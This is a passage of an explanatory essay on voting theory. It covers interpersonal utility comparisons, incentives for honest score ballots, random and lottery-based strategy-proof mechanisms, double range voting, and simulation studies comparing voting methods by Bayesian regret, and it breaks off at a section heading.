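*VNM expected utility theory* suggests giving everyone's utilities the same mean and variance, so that nobody can dominate a group's decisions by reporting huge numbers. Only the variances affect who wins. The standard deviation of Maya's three utilities is 0.419, and that of Leo's is 0.432. If we divide each voter's utilities by their own standard deviation, the gap between A and C becomes 2.39 for Maya and 2.31 for Leo, so A wins. This happens only because Leo puts B closer to one end of the scale than Maya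 does, so B breaks the tie between A and C even though it has no chance of winning.

Equal variance also favours voters with a single favourite. With ten candidates, the standard deviation is 0.3 for a voter who gives one candidate 1 and the rest 0, and 0.5 for a voter who gives five candidates 1 and five 0. After the adjustment, the gap between good and bad candidates is two thirds larger for the voter with one favourite. One can defend this as compensation, since that voter's scores don't affect the choice among the other nine. But the post concedes that the method doesn't ensure the same fairness in a one-off decision, and an election is close to a one-off decision.

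Money could serve as the outside standard that Luce and Raiffa were looking for if another dollar were worth the same to everyone. We could then ask voters how many dollars each candidate was worth to them. But Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argues that a dollar usually means less to the rich, so a wealthy minority could buy the result by bidding high.

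Money and zero-one normalisation can lead to opposite conclusions, as Peitler and Schlag show with a monopolist who sells to students and adults. If the firm may charge different prices, students pay $20 and gain $10,000 in total, and adults pay $35 and gain $61,250. If it must charge everyone $30, students gain $2,500 and adults gain $80,000. Measured in money, the single price is better by $11,250. Peitler and Schlag then put each group on a scale from 0, for buying nothing, to 1, for getting the product at cost. The single price lowers the students' score from 0.25 to about 0.06 and raises the adults' score from 0.25 to about 0.33. With equal numbers of students and adults, separate prices are better on this scale.

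Harsanyi's more ambitious proposal relies on an imagined observer who can compare being Maya under A with being Leo under C, and who has preferences between lotteries over such lives. Philosophers call these extended preferences. If they satisfy the vNM axioms, a single utility function covers both people in the same units. Suppose the observer gives 0.6 to being Maya under A, 0.4 to being Maya under C, 0 to being Leo under A and 1 to being Leo under C. If the observer also respects Maya's and Leo's own lottery choices, B gets 0.54 for Maya and 0.2 for Leo.

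In Harsanyi's second theorem, which Greaves also discusses, the observer has an equal chance of turning out to be anyone. This setup settles both the units and the weights. The averages are 0.3 for A, 0.37 for B and 0.7 for C, so C is best. The philosopher John Rawls imagined people in a similar state of ignorance but thought they would care only about the worst position they might end up in.

The observer's numbers are hard to find. Another observer might give Maya's lives 1 and 0 and Leo's lives numbers in between, and A would win. We can't ask which observer's choices are right in the way we could ask about Maya's, because nobody ever has to choose between becoming Maya and becoming Leo. Sen made this point in an imaginary dialogue that Greaves reproduces. In it, a character representing Sen can't relate Harsanyi's numbers to observed behaviour any better than Harsanyi can relate Sen's.

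Pivato suggests that we have some practice at such comparisons. People say they were happier at university than at school, and they decide whether to have therapy, get an education or take an addictive drug, all of which may change what they want later. In a sense, they are comparing the lives of different people. That makes extended preferences less mysterious, though choosing between my possible future selves is still very different from choosing between Maya and Leo.

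Finally, we could choose a common unit for fairness, without claiming anything about voters' feelings. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (2019) gives this kind of reason for zero-one normalisation, which stops people from overshadowing others by reporting extremely high utilities. On this view, each voter gets the same range for the same reason that each gets one ballot, even if Maya has more at stake than Leo.

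I find this the most defensible reason for giving everyone the same scale in an election, but it justifies less than supporters of score voting often want. The candidate with the most support when voters have equal allowances may not be the one who does the most good. Equality alone also doesn't favour adding utilities, since plurality and the Borda count give every voter the same points to distribute too. Equal ranges don't give voters equal influence on every contest either. After D enters, for example, Rosa has a tenth of Tom's influence on the choice between A and B.

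Caradonna and Raines offer a general account of why there are so many candidates for the common unit. They call utilities comparable if there is some change, defined without reference to anyone's preferences, that raises everyone's utility by the same amount. For people who maximise expected utility, a shift in the chances can serve as the unit if everyone welcomes it. Here are three ways to replace B with a lottery between A and C:

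| Chance of A | Chance of C | Maya's gain | Leo's gain | Winner if both gains count as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.05 | A and C tie |
| 72% | 28% | 0.02 | 0.08 | A |
| 78% | 22% | 0.08 | 0.02 | C |

In the second row, a gain of 0.02 counts as one unit for Maya and a gain of 0.08 counts as one unit for Leo, so the gap between A and C is worth 50 units to Maya and 12.5 to Leo. Both voters welcome all three shifts, and their lottery choices don't determine which shift should be the unit. Caradonna and Raines attribute the missing weights in Harsanyi's theorem to this freedom to choose the unit. They also show that if people agree on the best and worst outcomes, as with prizes of money, using a shift from the worst to the best as the unit produces relative utilitarianism. Voters usually disagree about which candidate is best, so that shift is rarely available in an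 election.

### Whether the total is a total of well-being

Even if we settled the weights, Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark would deny that Harsanyi had justified utilitarianism, the view that we should add up well-being. They argue that Harsanyi added up vNM utilities, and that his theorem doesn't show that these measure well-being. We met the same problem with the cautious voter, whose vNM utility was the square root of riskless value. Bernoulli's hypothesis, if true, would solve it.

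Suppose there are two such voters with opposite preferences and, for the sake of argument, a common unit:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One voter's riskless value | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| The other voter's riskless value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total riskless value | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total vNM utility | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |

Harsanyi would say B wins because B has the highest total utility. Sen could say that all three candidates produce the same total well-being, and that the group prefers B because it adds the square roots of individual well-being, which favours an equal distribution. Sen insisted there is "no obligation" to talk only about vNM values. Harsanyi replied that Sen was recommending an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation" for people who were utilitarians in practice.

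Greaves suspects that Harsanyi and Sen were talking past each other. Perhaps Harsanyi believed that a quantity has a definite meaning only if there is a way to measure it, while Sen thought we could tell by introspection how large a gain in well-being is. Greaves rejects both positions. She argues that "well-being" had no definite scale before decision theory. If she is right, whether Harsanyi's result deserves the name "utilitarianism" is a question about words.

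The example partly supports her. Both cautious voters prefer B for certain to a coin toss between A and C, since B has a utility of 0.71 for each of them and the toss has an expected utility of only 0.5. A group that added riskless values would be indifferent between the two, which violates the Pareto premise. So anyone who accepts Harsanyi's premises must prefer B here, whatever they call the numbers. But the dispute is about more than words for someone who thinks adding riskless values is right and is willing to give up the Pareto premise.

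Pivato (2010), in *Risky social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, considers two replies to Sen. One is that a group would be paternalistic if it ignored its members' attitudes to risk, because it might take risks that they wouldn't take themselves. Pivato isn't satisfied with this, partly because it is unclear why attitudes to risk should matter when the options involve no risk. The other reply is to let a risk-neutral delegate answer the lottery questions for each person. The delegate wants what that person wants but isn't cautious about getting it, so adding the delegates' vNM utilities amounts to adding riskless values.

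This works as a thought experiment, but it gives us no way to fill in a ballot. A delegate for the cautious voter has to know that B is halfway between C and A. If the voter can tell the delegate this, the voter doesn't need the lottery.

Caradonna and Raines answer a different part of the objection, that nothing favours vNM utilities over other numbers that rank the options the same way. They show that if people's preferences are sufficiently varied, the only representations that can share a unit in their sense are vNM utilities, their logarithms and certain mixtures of the two. Adding the logarithms leads to a rule that multiplies people's gains over the worst outcome. Their result is a good reason to take adding vNM utilities seriously, but they don't claim that comparable utilities reflect what anyone actually feels.

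### Fairness to the losers

Harsanyi's second premise, that the group itself satisfies the vNM axioms, also has critics. The economist Peter Diamond questioned it in 1967, and Jobst gives an example. Suppose we can give $1 million to either of two strangers. If the two gifts are equally good, independence implies that tossing a coin for the money is just as good as choosing one of them. But most people would think the coin toss is better because it is fairer.

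One reply is to count the fairness as part of the outcome. *VNM expected utility theory* describes a mother who would rather toss a coin for a car than give it outright to her son or her daughter. We could count "her son gets the car after a fair toss" as slightly better than "her son gets the car". That restores consistency, but the theorem assumes it doesn't matter where the chances come from. In an election, the group would also need two utilities for each candidate, depending on how that candidate came to power.

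The objection matters for voting even though elections normally don't use lotteries to choose the winner, because we used independence for the group to show that B's utility had to be a weighted sum. Without independence, B could win. Jobst mentions a rule that gives more weight to people who do badly. With two voters on a common scale, it adds three times the lower utility to the higher one. For Maya and Leo, A and C each get 1, while B gets 0.7 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.3. A coin toss between A and C gets 2, so the rule also favours the fair lottery.

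Anyone who thinks a compromise candidate can be fairer than either side's favourite therefore has a reason to reject Harsanyi's premise, and so his argument that the group must add utilities. The alternative rule requires even more comparisons between people than adding does, because we have to know who is worse off as well as who gains more.

### How accurate the comparison has to be

Most of these proposals are attempts to find an exact exchange rate between one voter's utilities and another's. Pivato, following a suggestion Sen made in 1970, asks how much we can do with a rough one. If Zara and her family are healthy, safe and comfortable while Juan's family are dying of haemorrhagic fever, we can tell who is better off without a theory of measurement, but we may have no idea if their circumstances are similar.

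In the 2010 version of this approach, Pivato allows a range of weights. One option ranks above another if it has a higher total under every weight in the range. If the order of the totals changes with the weights, the two options remain unranked.

Suppose we are confident only that neither voter's range from worst to best is more than twice the other's. That doesn't settle the choice between A and C for Maya and Leo, since any difference between their ranges breaks the tie. But it does settle the choice between A and B for Rosa and Tom once D is in the race. Rosa's preference for A is only a tenth of her range, while Tom's preference for B is the whole of his, so B beats A unless Rosa's range is at least ten times Tom's.

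A comparison may be missing because we don't know the true exchange rate between Maya's and Leo's utilities, or because there isn't one. Pivato distinguishes these cases. In the first, we can treat the rate like any other uncertain quantity and use our best estimate, and Pivato proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem for this case. In the second, there is nothing to estimate, and leaving A and C unranked may be the only correct answer. Comparisons can also be missing because individual voters are torn between candidates. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) continues earlier work on combining such voters' incomplete preferences, and finds rules that respect some forms of unanimity that the earlier rules overlook.

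Misstating individual voters' ranges matters less in a large electorate than in one with two voters. Suppose 1,000 voters have Maya's preferences and 800 have Leo's, and that their true ranges vary widely. On the zero-one scale, A beats C by 1,000 to 800. If the average range is the same in both groups, A also has the higher total in true units, however badly the scale misstates each voter's range. C would have the higher total only if the average range in Leo's group were more than 25% larger. Individual errors therefore matter little if they are unrelated to how people vote, but a great deal if the people with the most to lose are all on the same side, as they would be if the 800 were the ones facing deportation.

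## Whether a ballot can be made to report lottery utilities

A total of scores is a total of lottery utilities only if voters write those utilities on their ballots, and score voting often gives them a reason not to. Take a voter whose utilities are 1 for A, 0.7 for B and 0 for C, on a ballot with scores from 0 to 1. Here are two elections in which only this voter's ballot is still to come:

| Totals so far for A, B and C | Winner if the voter gives B 0.7 | Winner if the voter exaggerates |
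|---|---|---|
| 50, 50.4, 20 | B | A, if the voter gives B 0 |
| 20, 50, 50.8 | C | B, if the voter gives B 1 |

In the first election, giving B an honest score of 0.7 helps B defeat the voter's favourite. In the second, that score isn't enough to stop C from winning. The voter values B equally in both elections, but should lower B's score in the first and raise it in the second.

*Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems* (Smith 2005) shows that a voter who knows everyone else's ballots never needs a score between the ends of the scale. Real voters have to guess how others will vote, but in a large election they can usually ignore the chance of a near-tie between three or more candidates. Their best strategy is then to give the top score to whichever of the two most likely contenders they prefer and the bottom score to the other. They also give every other candidate a top or bottom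 score, depending on whether they prefer that candidate to its likely rivals in a close finish.

In small elections, an intermediate score can serve a voter better than a 0 or a 1, but the best score isn't always the honest one. In one of Smith's examples, a voter has utilities of 10, 5 and 0 for A, B and C, and knows only that the other voters' totals are either 1, 1.1 and 1 or 0, 1.1 and 1.2. Scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 elect A in the first case and B in the second, which no ballot of 0s and 1s can do. But any score for B between 0.1 and 0.9 works equally well. In another example, one of the other ballots is known, one is random, and B's utility is 0.832. In 25 million simulated elections, scoring B honestly gave the voter an average utility of 0.844, while scores of 0 and 1 gave 0.836 and 0.835. The best score Smith found was about 0.58, which gave 0.851.

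The best ballot may even put candidates in the wrong order. Suppose a voter expects two liberals to tie with each other and two conservatives to tie with each other, but doesn't know which pair will lead. The voter should give 1 to the better liberal and the better conservative, and 0 to the other two. That ballot scores a conservative above a liberal even if the voter prefers both liberals to both conservatives.

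For strategic voters in a large election, a longer scale adds nothing to approval voting. Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove that two additive rules are strategically equivalent in large elections if they have the same extreme ballots, meaning those that aren't mixtures of other ballots. In both score voting and approval voting, the extreme ballots use only the top and bottom scores. The result does not hold for small electorates, although the working paper *Overstating* finds that even there, extra grades don't significantly change the set of possible winners.

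### Honest rules that use chance

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem leaves open whether a rule could make honest voting each voter's best strategy by choosing the winner partly by lot. *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard 1977) answered this for ranked ballots. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard 1978) covered any ballot with a finite number of possible responses, including score ballots from 0 to 10 or 0 to 99.

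Suppose a voting rule gives each voter, whatever their utilities, a ballot that is best no matter what the others do. Gibbard proved that such a rule must be a random mixture of unilateral procedures, in which only one voter's ballot can affect the outcome, and duple procedures, in which only two candidates, fixed in advance, can win. For example, officials could draw one ballot at random and elect that voter's favourite, or draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them.

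A unilateral procedure can use the voter's scores without rewarding false reports, but then it cannot guarantee the election of a candidate whom every voter likes best. Aanund Hylland proved this in an unpublished paper, and Dutta, Peters and Sen (2005) give a simpler proof in *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes*. With three or more candidates, a rule that never rewards a false report of utilities and always elects a unanimous favourite when there is one must be a random dictatorship. Such a rule gives each voter a fixed chance of choosing the winner and ignores everything on the ballot except the favourite. Dutta and his co-authors give the example of 1,000 voters who have 1,000 different favourites and all put the same other candidate second. That candidate may be an excellent compromise but has no chance of winning under a random dictatorship.

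So a rule that uses B's 0.7 and never gives voters a reason to misreport their utilities must sometimes reject a candidate whom everyone likes best. There is a small exception if voters' utilities for different candidates can't be arbitrarily close together. Dutta and colleagues found another rule for that case that gives voters no reason to misreport, but as the smallest permitted gap shrinks, the outcomes of such rules approach those of a random dictatorship wherever they converge.

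We could require only that honesty is best on average for voters who expect the others to be honest too. Kikuchi and Koriyama (2023), in *A General Impossibility Theorem on Pareto Efficiency and Bayesian Incentive Compatibility*, show that even this is incompatible with efficiency unless one person is a dictator. They call a rule efficient if no other rule would give someone a higher expected payoff, and no one a lower one, before people learn their own preferences. They prove that a rule is efficient only if it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. Anyone with a positive weight of no more than half the total can then gain by raising their best option's score to 1 and lowering their worst option's score to 0.

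For example, suppose a voter's utilities for two candidates, on a scale that everyone shares, are 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B. Honest scores would give A a lead of 0.1, but the voter can raise that lead to 1 by scoring A at 1 and B at 0. If everyone exaggerates like this, the election becomes a majority vote, and the scores no longer reflect who cares most.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to voters whose utilities already run from 0 to 1, because it assumes that any combination of payoffs between 0 and 1 is possible. These voters' best and worst candidates are already at the ends of the scale, so they can only misreport their utilities for the candidates in between. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite an earlier result by Börgers and Postl that covers one such case, where two people, like Maya and Leo, rank three options in opposite orders. In that case too, no efficient rule makes honest reporting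 best for both people unless one of them is a dictator.

Honesty is easier to reward when the same people make many decisions, because a rule can make them give up influence on one decision to gain influence on another. Voters can't make such trades in a single presidential election. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007) showed how to come close to any efficient rule by linking many independent copies of a decision. *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (Braverman, 2021) uses budgets of tokens for a similar purpose.

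### Honest answers from one person

Getting honest utilities is difficult even from one person with no rivals. A person asked a series of hypothetical questions about lotteries has no reason to answer carefully, but if we carry out every lottery, the prizes already won may change the value of the next one. Feige and Tennenholtz, in *Responsive Lotteries*, solve this with a single lottery. The person reports a utility for each option, a formula uses the report to set each option's probability, and the person receives whichever option the lottery picks.

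If the chances are proportional to the reported utilities, a voter can gain by misreporting. Our voter's honest report of 1, 0.7 and 0 would give A a 59% chance and B a 41% chance, for an expected utility of 0.88. Reporting 0 for B would make A certain to win and raise the expected utility to 1.

One formula that does work is the quadratic lottery for three options. If x is the reported utility of the middle option, on a scale where the worst is 0 and the best is 1, the chances are

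- (4 − x²)/6 for the best option,
- (1 + 2x)/6 for the middle one,
- (1 − x)²/6 for the worst.

These are the results for our voter, whose true utility for B is 0.7:

| Report for B | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0.783 |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 33.3% | 4.2% | 0.858 |
| 0.7 | 58.5% | 40.0% | 1.5% | 0.865 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0.850 |

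The honest report is best, because reporting x when the middle option's true utility is u lowers expected utility by exactly (x − u)²/6.

A machine that Smith described on a mailing list makes the reason easier to see. Joe reports his utilities, and the machine picks three prizes and a random probability. It then gives Joe either the middle prize or a lottery that yields the best prize with that probability and the worst otherwise, whichever is better according to his report. If Joe misstates his utility for the middle prize, he will sometimes get the option he likes less.

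Smith says honesty is Joe's only best strategy, but Joe can do better by misreporting the order of his preferences. If he pretends that his favourite is a close second, with a utility of 0.99, the machine will nearly always give it to him for certain. The quadratic lottery prevents this. It is equivalent to giving the person the reported favourite half the time, giving the reported second choice one sixth of the time, and running Smith's machine the remaining third of the time, with its probability drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Pretending that A is a close second to B would now lower our voter's expected utility from 0.865 to about 0.85.

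The lottery has two practical drawbacks. More than 40% of the time, our voter doesn't get A, and she has little incentive to report her utilities precisely. Reporting 0.6 or 0.8 for B instead of 0.7 lowers her expected utility by less than 0.002. Feige and Tennenholtz point out that we can give people their reported favourite most of the time and run the lottery otherwise, but this weakens the incentive further. If we run the lottery 1% of the time, the loss from the same error falls below 0.00002. They suggest using only about four options, with a slider for each and a pie chart of the chances that updates as the person moves the sliders.

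One of their applications resembles an election. A company wants to buy its employees gift certificates and gets a discount if nearly all the certificates are for the same chain of shops. It runs a responsive lottery for a small sample of employees, with cash prizes of $50 and $100 among the options for calibration. Each of them receives the prize the lottery picks, and the company uses their reports to choose a chain for everyone else. This works because people in the sample get their own prizes and presumably don't mind which certificates their colleagues get. Neither condition holds in a presidential election, where all voters get the same president and care who governs everyone else.

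A country could instead draw one voter at random and choose the president by a responsive lottery based on that voter's ballot. Every voter would then have a reason to report lottery utilities honestly. But if all voters had the same utilities as our voter, the quadratic lottery would still reject A more than 40% of the time, although A is everyone's favourite. Hylland's theorem implies that any method that gives voters this reason to be honest must sometimes reject a unanimous favourite.

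Using the scores brings some benefit. In *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2018) ask what share of the highest possible total utility an honest rule can guarantee on average, whatever the voters' utilities. They use zero-one normalisation, which they concede is "arguably ad hoc". With three candidates and many voters, no honest rule based only on rankings can guarantee more than 64.1%. A rule that draws one voter, then sometimes elects that voter's favourite and sometimes runs the quadratic lottery, guarantees more than 66%. They also prove that no honest rule of any kind can guarantee 94%.

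### Double range voting, step by step

Double range voting keeps ordinary score voting and adds a second ballot on which honesty pays. Forest Simmons had the main idea in 2009, and Smith, Jobst and Jameson Quinn contributed to it. The rules are as follows:

1. Each voter fills in two score ballots. One asks the voter to be honest, and the voter may use the other strategically.
2. Officials add up the strategic ballots. Call the candidates who come first, second and third A, B and C.
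3. Officials define a lottery that yields C with probability p and B otherwise, where p is the share of strategic ballots that put C above B.
4. Each honest ballot counts as one vote, either for A or for the lottery. It counts for A if its score for A is greater than p times its score for C plus 1 − p times its score for B. If at least half of the honest ballots count for A, A takes office.
5. If most of them favour the lottery, A still takes office with probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number such as 0.001. Otherwise, officials draw one strategic ballot at random. C takes office if that ballot puts C above B, and B does if not.

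Suppose p is 0.3, and a voter's utilities are 0.5 for A, 0.4 for B, 1 for C and 0 for some other candidate. The lottery is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58, so an honest ballot counts for the lottery. If the voter instead gives A a 0.6, perhaps to make A look better than B, the ballot counts for A. When that one vote decides the majority, the voter gets A for certain and loses an ε chance of the lottery, which is worth 0.08 more.

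No false score can make up for this loss. The honest ballots affect only the choice between A and a small chance of the lottery, because the strategic ballots alone determine who A, B and C are and how large p is. In a majority vote between two options, supporting the one you like less can never help you.

In this election, any score for A below 0.58 would have had the same effect as 0.5. A voter who knew p and the three leading candidates in advance could safely write 0.1. The exact score matters because voters don't know which lottery they will face, and only honest scores count toward the option they prefer for every possible p. This is true only if voters satisfy the axioms. If a voter weighs a 70% chance as if it were 53%, there may be no score for B that is right for every lottery.

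Gibbard's and Hylland's theorems still apply to the method as a whole. Voters have the usual reasons to exaggerate on their strategic ballots, and those ballots nearly always decide the election. Voters can safely be honest on the other ballot only because it has so little effect on the result. Suppose a single vote has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the majority, and ε is 0.001. Reporting the false 0.6 then lowers the voter's expected utility by less than a billionth of the difference in utility between their best and worst candidates.

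Smith thinks ε would have to be above 0.001 for enough voters to choose their honest scores carefully, though he notes that people already vote in large democracies even though the selfish benefit is negligible. Raising ε strengthens the incentive, but then chance decides more elections. If ε is 1, officials always carry out the lottery when most honest ballots favour it, and Smith expects the winners to be much like those of score voting followed by a runoff between the top two. Another suggestion is to give the backup candidate a short part of the term instead of holding the draw. Voters would then have to weigh periods of time as well as chances.

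### Scores that nobody adds

Double range voting gives an honest score an exact meaning for each voter. In the example, a 0.5 for A is correct because it makes the ballot count for the option the voter prefers, whatever lottery the strategic ballots produce. But the rules use honest scores only to determine which of two options each voter prefers, and then count the voters on each side. They never add one voter's honest scores to another's.

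The method therefore can't supply the common unit that adding utilities requires. If we double all of a voter's honest scores, both sides of the comparison in step 4 double, and the ballot counts for the same option as before. Maya's and Leo's honest ballots each count as one vote, even if C would deport Maya.

No reward made up only of chances of electing candidates can fix this. Two voters whose utilities differ only in scale rank every lottery the same way, so any ballot that is best for one is also best for the other. We therefore can't give both a positive reason to report their true stakes. *Continuity and Incentive Compatibility in Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Ehlers, Majumdar and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result, that every honest cardinal method satisfying a continuity condition must be ordinal. Kikuchi and Koriyama take this to mean that the method responds to a change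 in someone's utilities only if their expected-utility ranking changes.

Smith presented double range voting as proof that scores have meaning. Lundell called the argument circular because voters need to know what utility is before they can report it. The method does presuppose that voters have preferences between lotteries, but those preferences don't depend on any voting rule, so presupposing them doesn't undermine the argument.

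Lundell also asked what would stop him from voting 1, 0, 0 if A and B were the favourites and C was far behind. A defender of the method answered that the honest ballot decides only between a lottery and a certainty. Lundell objected that a sincere vote would be more likely to help B defeat A than to decide anything about a lottery. That is a good objection to a single score ballot, but Lundell overlooked that this method uses two separate ballots. He can give B a 0 on the strategic ballot, and he would gain nothing by doing the same on the honest one.

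Another participant complained that no clear description of the method existed and that voters wouldn't know how much utility to expect from each candidate. Smith replied that voters take less time to score candidates than to rank them. That doesn't show that their scores match their lottery preferences, because people who score quickly may not be thinking about lotteries. The method also assumes that filling in the honest ballot takes no effort. A voter who would need an evening to decide between 0.5 and 0.6 has almost no selfish reason to do so.

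Another problem, raised in the description of the method itself, is that if officials publish the totals of the honest ballots, voters may care about who gets the "moral victory" as well as who takes office. A voter who wants A to look popular could give A a 1 on both ballots, since the risk of a worse result is so small. Officials could avoid this by keeping the honest totals secret, but then nobody could use them to estimate which candidate the voters value most.

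## Ranking voting methods by the utility of their winners

No ballot can show how much one voter has at stake compared with another, so ballots can't identify the utilitarian winner of a real election. Researchers therefore compare voting methods using simulated voters. A computer gives each voter a utility for every candidate, turns the utilities into ballots and counts the ballots by each method. It then measures how far each method's winner falls short of the utilitarian winner in total utility, and repeats the process thousands or millions of times.

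Here is one such election, with five voters:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three voters | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Each of two voters | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 3 | 3.8 | 0 |

B is the utilitarian winner, and score voting elects B if voters score honestly. Plurality elects A by three votes to two. Electing A gives 0.8 fewer units of utility than electing B.

Bayesian regret is the average of this loss over all the simulated elections. If U(x) is the sum of the voters' utilities for candidate x, then

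regret = average of [U(utilitarian winner) − U(actual winner)].

Regret grows with the number of voters and the size of their utilities, which makes it hard to compare between studies. Social utility efficiency avoids this by using a random choice of candidate as a baseline:

efficiency = [average U(actual winner) − average U(random candidate)] / [average U(utilitarian winner) − average U(random candidate)].

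A method that always elects the utilitarian winner has an efficiency of 100%, and picking a candidate at random has an efficiency of 0%. In the election above, a random candidate yields 2.27 on average. Plurality's winner improves on that by 0.73 and the utilitarian winner by 1.53, so plurality's efficiency is 0.73/1.53, or about 48%. Equivalently, efficiency is 1 minus the ratio of the method's regret to the regret of a random choice.

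### Smith's simulations

Smith's paper *range voting* (December 2000) compares 31 voting systems. Many are the same counting rule tested with honest voters and again with strategic ones, and a few are deliberately bad, such as electing a random candidate. Smith tried 144 combinations of settings, with 5 to 200 voters, two to five candidates and six ways of generating utilities. Each regret figure is an average over at least 666,666 elections.

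In the simplest utility model, every utility is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Another model gives each voter and candidate a position from −1 to 1 on up to four issues. To find a voter's utility for a candidate, the program multiplies their positions on each issue, adds the products and then adds a random number. The last model draws utilities from a normal distribution.

Smith's honest score voters give their favourite the top score, their least favourite the bottom score and everyone else proportionate scores in between. Honest approval voters approve the candidates who are better than average for them. Strategic voters look at a poll that names two frontrunners and, on a ranked ballot, put the one they prefer first and the other last.

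The table shows results for 20 voters and five candidates with utilities between 0 and 1, with Smith's regrets also converted to efficiencies. The Condorcet method elects any candidate who beats every rival head to head. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes.

| Method | Regret, honest voters | Efficiency | Regret, strategic voters | Efficiency |
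|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score voting | 0.049 | 97% | 0.316 | 79% |
| Borda count | 0.131 | 91% | 0.702 | 53% |
| Approval voting | 0.206 | 86% | 0.316 | 79% |
| Condorcet method | 0.222 | 85% | 0.863 | 43% |
| Instant-runoff voting | 0.323 | 78% | 0.915 | 39% |
| Plurality | 0.486 | 68% | 0.915 | 39% |

Score voting had the lowest regret, or tied for it, in all 144 settings when every method was tested with the same kind of voter. With three to five candidates, plurality had 3 to 10 times as much regret as score voting if voters were honest, and 2.3 to 3 times as much if they were strategic. When Smith simulated voters who misjudged their own utilities, score voting still had the lowest regret, but large errors shrank its lead. With 200 voters and five candidates, its regret was 3.49, against 3.86 for plurality and 4.75 for a random choice.

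The table looks less decisive if different methods encourage different behaviour. Honest voters using the Condorcet method do better than strategic voters using score voting (0.222 against 0.316). Smith saw this loophole but thought voters would have to be deluded to be honest under one method and strategic under the other.

The strategic columns also depend on how Smith chose the frontrunners in the polls. Because the utility models favour no candidate, Smith always used the first two candidates on the list, regardless of what the voters thought of them. Strategic plurality therefore amounts to a majority vote between two randomly chosen candidates. Smith tested that procedure as a separate system, and its regret is also 0.915. Real frontrunners are presumably more popular than randomly chosen candidates.

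*A welfarist critique of social choice theory* (Lehtinen 2015) reports that in other simulations, strategic voting led to the utilitarian winner being elected more often under every common method studied so far. Lehtinen attributes this to candidates with broad support attracting more strategic votes than candidates with devoted fans and many enemies. In Smith's table, by contrast, strategic voting nearly doubles plurality's regret. Voters' knowledge of each other can evidently matter as much as the counting rule.

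Independent random utilities also make nearly every election close. With 200 voters and four candidates, choosing the winner by lot gives a total regret of only 4.21 units, or about 0.02 per voter on a scale from 0 to 1. Honest plurality has 5.8 times the regret of honest score voting there, but the regrets per voter are 0.006 and 0.001. Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015), in *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, call this kind of model unrealistic because it produces almost equal vote shares in large plurality elections.

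### A later study and the choice of units

Green-Armytage and his co-authors based some of their elections on German surveys from 1977 to 2008, in which respondents rated politicians on a "thermometer". They treated the ratings as utilities and built 126,637 elections with three candidates each. They then measured how often each of 54 voting rules elected the utilitarian winner when everyone voted honestly. They also measured how often the honest result was safe, meaning that no group of voters who preferred another candidate could elect that candidate by changing their ballots.

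| Method | Elects the utilitarian winner | Safe from strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Score voting, ratings as given | 100% | 18.1% |
| Score voting, ratings rescaled from 0 to 1 | 95.5% | 70.3% |
| Borda count | 95.4% | 62.3% |
| Approval voting | 95.4% | 71.9% |
| Condorcet method with instant runoff | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| Plurality | 90.3% | 77.5% |

American survey data gave similar results. Green-Armytage and colleagues recommend the fifth method, which elects the candidate who beats every rival head to head and uses an instant runoff if no candidate does. It gives up very little efficiency and is much harder to manipulate.

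Score voting gets 100% in the first row because the same numbers serve as the ballots and as the true utilities. When each voter's ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, score voting beats the Borda count by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If we took the rescaled ratings as the true utilities instead, the second row would be 100% and the first would drop to about 95.5%, because the two versions would still disagree in the same elections. So we can't tell from these data which version is better without deciding whether one respondent's point is worth as much as another's. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how comparable the ratings are between people.

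The same decision explains why Smith and the political scientist Samuel Merrill got different results for two-candidate elections. In Smith's simulation with 20 voters, majority voting had a regret of 0.142, an efficiency of about 81%. Merrill had reported 100% in 1984, and Smith suspected a bug in Merrill's program. Merrill had put every voter's utilities on the same scale before adding them. With two candidates, this makes the gap between them the same size for every voter, so the majority's choice always has the higher total. Smith added the utilities without rescaling them, so the majority's choice could have the lower total, as when 51% slightly prefer one candidate and 49% strongly prefer the other.

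With two candidates, honest score voting in Smith's study does no better than a majority vote, because voters rescale their utilities to give one candidate the top score and the other the bottom score, however little they care who wins. This rescaling causes all the regret of honest score voting in the study. If voters reported their unscaled utilities, the regret would be zero by definition.

Smith's issue model also has built-in comparisons between voters. A voter with a position of 0.1 on every issue has a tenth as much at stake in the candidates' positions as a voter with a position of 1. This assumption about whose preferences are stronger may be reasonable, but some moderates care a great deal about who wins.

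We can see how much the units matter by tripling those of the three voters who like A best:

| | Equal units | Three voters' units tripled |
|---|---|---|
| Total utility of A | 3 | 9 |
| Total utility of B | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| Regret of plurality, which elects A | 0.8 | 0 |
| Regret of honest score voting, which elects B | 0 | 1.6 |

The voters' choices between lotteries are the same in both columns, and so are their ballots, because each voter still uses the whole scale. Yet score voting is the better method in the first column and plurality in the second.

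### Lehtinen's defence of the comparisons

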